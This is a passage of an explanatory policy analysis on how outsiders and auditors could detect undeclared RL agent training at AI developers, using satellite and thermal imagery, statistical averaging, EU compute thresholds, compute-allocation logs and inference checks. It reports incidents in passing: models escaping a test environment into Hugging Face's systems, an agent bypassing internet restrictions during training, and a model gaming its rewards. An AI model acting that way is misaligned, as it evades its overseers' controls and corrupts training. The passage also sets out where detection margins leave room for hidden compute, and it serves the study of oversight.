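Estimates of individual sites avoid some of the guesswork in a company-wide power figure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the Abilene campus at 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment, as of 1 November 2026. Epoch AI based these figures on satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and regulatory filings. At the same ratio, 130,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 105 megawatts, an eighth of the site's total. But the estimate measures capacity, and the buildings and cooling units would look the same if an eighth of the existing chips switched to a different kind of work.

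Satellite images show construction better than ongoing activity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A site changes visibly for months during construction, but once it is finished, often only the number of vehicles changes between images. Capacity estimates are also rough. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

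Images can still reveal large discrepancies. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had been offered permits for 15. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested 350 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2, compared with a claimed capacity of 1 gigawatt. That 650-megawatt gap is about six times what the 10²⁶ FLOP run would draw at Abilene's ratio. In both cases, people knew which site to look at and had a specific claim or permit to check against the images. The Federation of American Scientists considers images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and its study covers mainly sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. A program with its own site would be just above that size for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need only about 10 megawatts, far below it.

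Thermal imaging comes closer to showing whether chips are in use. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to determine when a data centre has started operating. SynMax applied the method to Abilene's first unit, where it took warm heat exchangers as a sign of working chips and cold ones as a sign of idle or disconnected equipment. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal satellites often detect a site starting up days or weeks before any announcement. SynMax and SatVu sell such services and have an interest in making them look reliable, but detecting a start-up is plausible because a whole building warms up.

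A change of task is much harder to detect, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat whether they are pretraining a model, generating rollouts or answering customers. RL usually keeps chips less busy than pretraining does, so a building that switched from pretraining to RL might give off slightly less heat. A drop in customer use could have the same effect.

### Ordinary variation

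A developer's chip use also varies from hour to hour and week to week for reasons unrelated to undeclared training. Few companies publish figures on this, and most of those available are old or come from much smaller fleets.

Customer demand rises and falls over the day. In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day of the service that ran its V3 and R1 models. The service used 227 servers on average and 278 at the peak, 23% more, and at night DeepSeek moved spare servers to research and training. If half of OpenAI's fleet served customers and demand peaked by the same proportion, the peak would take up an extra 11% of the fleet. OpenAI's users are spread over more time zones, so its demand may vary less. Averaging over a week would also remove most of the daily cycle, but not a change in demand that lasts for weeks.

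Hardware fails often in a large run. The best-known record is Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, which covers 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 H100s. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to hardware. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Its speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because the chips slowed in the midday heat. When thousands of chips stopped or started together, the site's power draw could change within moments by tens of megawatts, more than the total draw of the 10²⁵ FLOP run. Newer chips and software may do better or worse, but no comparable public record exists for a fleet of a million chips.

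Declared training runs start and stop too. GPT-4.5's final run used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, or 10–26% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024. When a run of that size ends, the developer has to reassign those chips or leave them idle.

Runs also depart from their plans. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in February it had discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards. It then resumed from an earlier saved version. If the run was planned to last 90 days, repeating three of them would have added about 3% to its chip time, and a FLOP estimate based on the final model would not include the repeated work.

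Safety measures can add a new use of compute within weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute is monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored work took between a tenth and a third of the fleet, monitoring would take 2–7% of the fleet. At the upper end, this legitimate use would be almost as large as the undeclared 10²⁶ FLOP run.

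### What averaging can do

An outsider with many measurements can average them so that some of this variation cancels out. Suppose that each week somebody estimates what share of the fleet's work is missing from the developer's declaration. Each estimate has three parts:

estimated gap = undeclared program + consistent error + that week's random error

If the weekly random errors are independent and each has standard deviation s, their average over n weeks has standard deviation s/√n. Averaging over more weeks therefore reduces the random error but not the contribution of a steady program.

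As an illustration, let s be 5% of the fleet and n be 12 weeks, with no consistent error. A common test is to look for an average more than two standard deviations above zero:

2 × 5% ÷ √12 ≈ 2.9%

Random error alone would push the average above this limit only about 2% of the time. Over the 12 weeks, a program that took 7.5% of the fleet throughout would be far above the limit, while one that took 0.75% would be far below it.

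The table shows how many weeks it takes for the limit to fall to the size of the program. At that point, an outsider would still miss the program about half the time, so reliable detection would take longer. The shares are of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and each run lasts 90 days (about 13 weeks) at 10% utilisation. The 5% is invented, so the weeks are only illustrative.

| RL compute | H100-equivalents | Share of fleet | Time for the fleet to grow by as much, at 2025's pace | Weeks until the limit falls to this share |
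|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,300 | 0.07% | 4 hours | About 18,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13,000 | 0.75% | 2 days | About 180 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 130,000 | 7.5% | 2.5 weeks | 2 |

Under these favourable assumptions, averaging would reveal the largest run within about its first month. The run of 10²⁵ FLOP would end more than three years before the limit fell to its size. In a fleet three times larger, the largest run would use 2.5% of the chips, and the limit would take 16 weeks to fall to that level, slightly longer than the run would last.

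Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A failed cooling system or a popular new product affects several weeks in a row, so 12 weekly estimates contain less information than 12 independent ones. If the correlation between one week's error and the next week's is 0.5, and it halves with each further week, the 12-week limit rises from 2.9% to about 4.7%.

Consistent errors are a bigger problem because averaging does not reduce them. If other computing equipment added 20% to the power of OpenAI's servers, instead of Epoch AI's 14%, the estimate of the fleet would be about 5% too high every week, even after a year. Most of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI is of this kind, including the doubt about what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Similarly, if a developer labels agent training as serving customers or safety research in every weekly report, collecting more reports will not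 correct the mistake.

Comparing the fleet with its own past removes constant errors, but it works only if the program starts during the observation period and the fleet's growth rate is known accurately. If an outsider compares the 12 weeks before a suspected start with the 12 weeks after it, the limit rises to 4.1%, because both averages contain random error. A mistake of one percentage point in the monthly growth rate would add a false difference of about 2.8%, which is too large for a program of 0.75% to be detected.

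Public data are also far too sparse to reveal an undeclared program. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for only three year-ends, so a 90-day program could start and finish between two of those dates. Anthropic has published the breakdown of its research compute for a single week. An outsider would need frequent measurements of compute use, which would probably have to come from the developer's records or from the companies that run its data centres.

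### OpenAI's August 2026 pause

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had temporarily stopped some of its RL training. This provides a rough test of whether outsiders can detect a change in training, because the change happened before the company gave the details.

The change followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI then stopped all research-cluster jobs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through tools, and let the jobs resume one by one. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra was an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

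The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. OpenAI had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many jobs involving Astra or cyber capabilities also remained paused.

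No satellite image, power reading, thermal survey or spending estimate is publicly known to have shown the change before OpenAI disclosed it. News reports relied on the company's statements and interviews, and they disagreed on when the pause began. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, places the two-week pause in August, while Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July. OpenAI gave no start or end date, and no outside measurement has settled the question.

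The test has serious limits. OpenAI did not disclose how many chips the paused training had used, so nobody can calculate how large a signal to expect. The largest planned run was on hold, so outsiders would have had to notice that an expected increase had not happened. The company could also give the freed chips other work. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. If that work used the freed chips, neither the fleet total nor the heat from OpenAI's data centres would have changed much.

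The pause would also be hard to detect because it lasted only two weeks. With the invented 5% weekly error, the detection limit for a two-week average is 7.1% of the fleet. A pause affecting 130,000 chips would have been just above that limit at the end of 2025, but well below it in a fleet three times larger. The calculation therefore predicts that the pause would go undetected unless the training was very large or the chips were left idle. Energy analysts and investors may also have seen a change in private data, and it is unclear whether anyone was looking for one.

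Anthropic's pause is a similar case, with even less known about its timing. On 31 August, the company disclosed that it had stopped RL in higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of its RL had resumed by then. Again, the developer first reported the pause publicly, and no earlier outside measurement is known.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, is a slightly better test because it was broader and outsiders knew about it. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and later all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company had announced the halt by 26 September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed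 on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October.

Anyone monitoring OpenAI's data centres therefore had three weeks to report that training of the company's most capable models had restarted, and strong reason to look for it. No one is known to have publicly reported a restart in that period based on outside measurements, and no publicly reported outside estimate showed the halt either. The halt may have been too short to establish a clear low point, and OpenAI again published no compute figures.

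Even a clear drop in activity would not have revealed its cause. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, quotes online commenters who wondered whether developers might use safety pauses to explain training runs that were going badly, since outsiders could hardly tell the two apart. Similarly, a rise in power use could come from an undeclared program, a declared run, new monitoring or more customers, and the fleet total would not show which.

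## What a developer's own records could show

A developer's own records can distinguish between different uses of its chips, which a fleet total cannot do. A company that schedules jobs on a million chips has to keep track of which team runs what, on which chips and for how long. Regulators have so far asked for very little of this information. They mainly ask whether the compute used to train a single model exceeds a threshold, a test they adopted before RL used much compute.

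### Thresholds for a single model

In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws in California and New York use the same figure. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

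In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended thresholds on training compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, and models trained with less of it are generally less capable. They recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and companies repeated it many times for the same model. They knew that post-training could add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but the established scaling laws did not cover that gain. Leaving out 1% made little difference to the total, but the same rule leaves out half of it once RL uses as much compute as pretraining.

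*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU, also reviews several ways researchers have proposed to find large undeclared training runs. Cloud companies could identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks identify theirs, and tell regulators what kind of work those customers do. Use of tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough would suggest a large training run. Regulators could also keep a map of large clusters. The US order supported this by requiring companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

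RL makes all these signs less reliable. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 100,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed, but a 90-day RL run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 13,000 at 10% utilisation. The run can start from an existing base model, so there may be no new pretraining to find. Much of the work is inference, which a cloud company would expect from any AI business. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in games against itself and 10¹¹ to learn from that move, so over 99% of the compute went into playing.

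They also suggest comparing benchmark scores with declared compute, since a model that does unusually well may have had more training than its developer reported. That check is weaker now that a small amount of RL, or fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, can raise scores a lot.

### What the EU counts

The AI Act refers to "cumulative" training compute, and its explanatory text includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in that total. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute used to generate all 100.

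By the same reasoning, every RL rollout should count, including those the trainer discards. In the agent runs in *Divergent Paths*, generation took 89% of the operations, so counting only the trainer's work would give about a ninth of the true total.

The guidelines leave out evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments, which may use most of a program's compute. They also leave out the training of any model that serves only as a teacher. The RL that DeepSeek used to train its specialists for V3.2 would probably not count towards the final model, although the compute for the examples those specialists generated would.

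Erben and colleagues recommend a similar test. A computation counts if it updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. RL rollouts meet the second condition. But providers would not have to track in detail any techniques that together used less than 20% of training compute. The RL behind DeepSeek-R1 would fall below that threshold, since it used about 5% as many GPU-hours as training the base model.

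The permitted error is also larger than many RL runs. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. For a model trained with 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the size of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Honest estimates can differ by more than this. In 23 comparisons that Erben and colleagues examined, hardware-based estimates and estimates based on model size differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of misreporting.

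A frontier model that is already above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold also does not cross a new one when its developer gives it more RL. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. RL on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would use far less than that, though Cursor's reported training of Composer 2.5 would use far more.

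Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By Anthropic's account of their training compute, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below that threshold. The Commission could still designate such models based on their capabilities.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore legally obtain some of a developer's records. Its capacity to examine them is limited, since the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

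### Accounting for every GPU-hour

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, suggested a much fuller account. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI R&D, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the compute they can see is used as the company reports, and that the company has no other compute in use.

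Larsen and Dean worked out the details a week later. A company would log every workload in one database, with its GPU-hours, chip type and time window. For a research job, the entry would also identify the owner, the code, the datasets and any other jobs it started. For inference, the entry would give the model, the account, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It would also include a transcript, unless the company had agreed not to keep the customer's data.

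The company would then convert the hours to a common unit and sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also serves safety. About every two weeks, the company would publish the split along with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Larsen and Dean want the report to go through a channel where false statements are punishable. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial filings.

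Their invented example looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% |
| Idle (spares, downtime, new racks not yet in use) | 7% |

Larsen and Dean's breakdown has no separate line for RL. They count rollouts as internal inference, together with evaluations and the company's own coding agents, and then divide internal inference by purpose. Most agent training would fall in the 64%. A company could publish an accurate breakdown of this kind without revealing how much RL it does. If an agreement requires developers to declare agent training, the checker needs either a separate line for RL or access to the entries that make up the totals.

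### What an error of 6% would cover

Larsen and Dean think this basic procedure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even then. Nobody has built such a system, so the 6% is closer to a design target than a measured error rate. Larsen and Dean also say they published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

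If the figure is a share of all the company's compute, it would be a big improvement on outside estimates. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's fleet extends more than 25% below the median and 25% above it. But 6% of a frontier fleet is still a lot of chips, and the table shows how much RL they could do in 90 days.

| Fleet | 6% of the fleet, in H100-equivalents | RL at 5% utilisation | RL at 10% utilisation | RL at 20% utilisation |
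|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 105,000 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 71,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| OpenAI, fleet three times larger | 314,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Anthropic, fleet three times larger | 214,000 | 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

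At 10% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have exceeded the error by about a quarter in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and by about four fifths in Anthropic's. The same run would be well within the error in fleets three times larger. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is smaller than the error in every row.

The error would also be large compared with the limits the disclosures are meant to support. Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities R&D at 15% of a company's compute, so an error of six percentage points would be two fifths of the permitted amount. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly accelerating AI research) by a year.

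Individual records can reveal much smaller programs than the totals can. Larsen and Dean suggest that each report describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If one project takes a share p of the compute in that category, the chance that the sample includes it is

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

Suppose a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes 0.75% of the fleet and the company has wrongly listed it as non-capabilities research. That category takes 4% of the fleet in the example, so the run makes up about 19% of the category, and a sample of 30 would include it 99.8% of the time. A run a tenth as large would appear in 43% of samples. If that smaller run lasted 90 days, it would span six reports and have a 97% chance of appearing at least once.

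The auditor would still have to recognise the project as agent training, which a short written description might not make clear. The calculation also assumes that the run is in the log and in the sampled category. An auditor could sample the other categories in the same way, including the chips the company reports as idle. In the example, idle chips make up 7% of the fleet, about the same share as the 10²⁶ FLOP run would have used of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

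### Telling rollouts from other inference

For most of an RL run, the chips do the same kind of work as when they run a coding agent for customers or the company's own staff. An evaluation resembles RL even more closely, because it can use the same tasks, environments and scoring program.

| Work | Does a program score the attempt? | Does the output feed a weight update? | Where Larsen and Dean place it |
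|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's coding agent | Usually not | Sometimes | Serving customers, with a separate entry if the company trains on it |
| A coding agent used by the company's staff | Usually not | Sometimes | Internal inference |
| An evaluation | Yes | Normally not | Internal inference |
| RL rollouts | Yes | Yes, unless the trainer discards them | Internal inference |

A log of an inference job alone may not show whether the job contributes to training, because the reliable difference is what happens to the output afterwards. A job's classification can also become outdated. A developer may run an evaluation in March, keep the transcripts, and use the successful ones as training examples in June. A log entry correctly marked "does not feed into training" in March would then be wrong. Records that start from the training job are more dependable here. If every weight update has an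 entry listing its data, an auditor can trace the data back to the jobs that produced it and correct their classification.

Changes in a model's weights could also reveal RL training. A model that serves customers normally keeps the same weights for weeks, but RL changes them at every step. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps in about 198 hours, or one new version roughly every 70 seconds. A log of the exact version used in each inference job would therefore distinguish rollouts from evaluations of a finished model much better than a log of the model's name alone.

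Other records can show whether the log is complete. Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies already collect data on workloads for billing and performance monitoring. An auditor could compare a developer's logged GPU-hours with its cloud invoices. This comparison works best for a company like OpenAI, which rents most of its chips, and is less independent for Google, which owns its data centres. An auditor could also check total activity against electricity use, and the amount of agent training against purchases of RL environments. Staff may also know about work that the logs omit or mislabel. EU law already protects employees who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for such reports.

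An earlier proposal would have reduced the need for classification. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested that companies could be required to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and outputs of that research. Auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because anyone could check the published work. Those figures would leave 5% of compute for everything else, less than the 6% error in the later proposal. At OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, that 5% would still be enough for about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL in 90 days at 10% utilisation.

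### Limits on research compute or on internal use

People who want to slow AI development disagree about what to restrict, and the choice affects which records matter. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares a cap on research compute with limits on the models a company may use for its own AI research. A "lag" would allow only models that are, for example, nine months old, and a "freeze" would rule out any model above a set level of capability. They judge caps to be about as good as these limits or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has more long-term benefits. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers to block internal deployment, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

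Tadepalli gives an argument for restricting compute. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had also increased its research compute, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. If that is right, limiting the use of AI models in research would leave compute growth, a major cause of the acceleration, unrestricted.

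Under a cap, every GPU-hour of RL agent training uses up part of the allowance, so the auditor has to find and count the rollouts. A lag would let a company train a new agent with as much compute as it liked, as long as it did not use the agent for AI research until the waiting period ended. The amount of RL would then matter much less, but the auditor would need to know which model each internal job ran and when that model finished training.

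Lifland argues that a lag still needs verified compute records. Auditors would have to make sure that no internal job runs a restricted model, distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs, and account for all the company's chips. Lifland also warns against delaying only training runs, because research would continue and the company could apply all the accumulated improvements at once when it was allowed to train again.

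### Verifying inference or verifying training

An international agreement could temporarily stop all training, which would avoid the question of how much RL to allow. Inspectors would then have to verify that chips only run inference on permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts this with training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on FLOP. Training verification is probably harder to build but would allow some training to continue.

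An inspector can check inference by picking some outputs at random, running the same inputs through the permitted model, and comparing the results. RL rollouts would stand out because they come from weights that keep changing and soon differ from any version on the permitted list. If 0.75% of the monitored work came from unlisted weights, and every check worked, 400 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Like the sampling of projects, this method covers only compute that the inspector can monitor.

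Cryptographic proofs could replace the recomputation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic presents this as a possible tool for verifying limits on the pace of AI development. On its own, the proof does not establish whether anyone later used a response for training.

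Lui cautions against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, as interest in it grows among specialists. Lui does not consider the approach useless or argue for concentrating on training verification instead. RL supports that caution. Inference-only checks suit a complete halt to training, in which any weight update is a violation. If an agreement permits some RL, a weight update is not suspicious in itself, so inspectors have to measure how much training took place and compare it with what the developer declared.

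Neither approach can be used at scale yet. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

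Two developers have recently given outside organisations regular internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covered agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

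Neither company is known to have said whether this access covers compute records. An employee's access might include some job logs, but employees of a large company do not normally see every team's work. The audit Larsen and Dean describe would require the complete log, independent records to compare it with, such as cloud invoices, and the right to choose entries at random and examine the code and data behind them.
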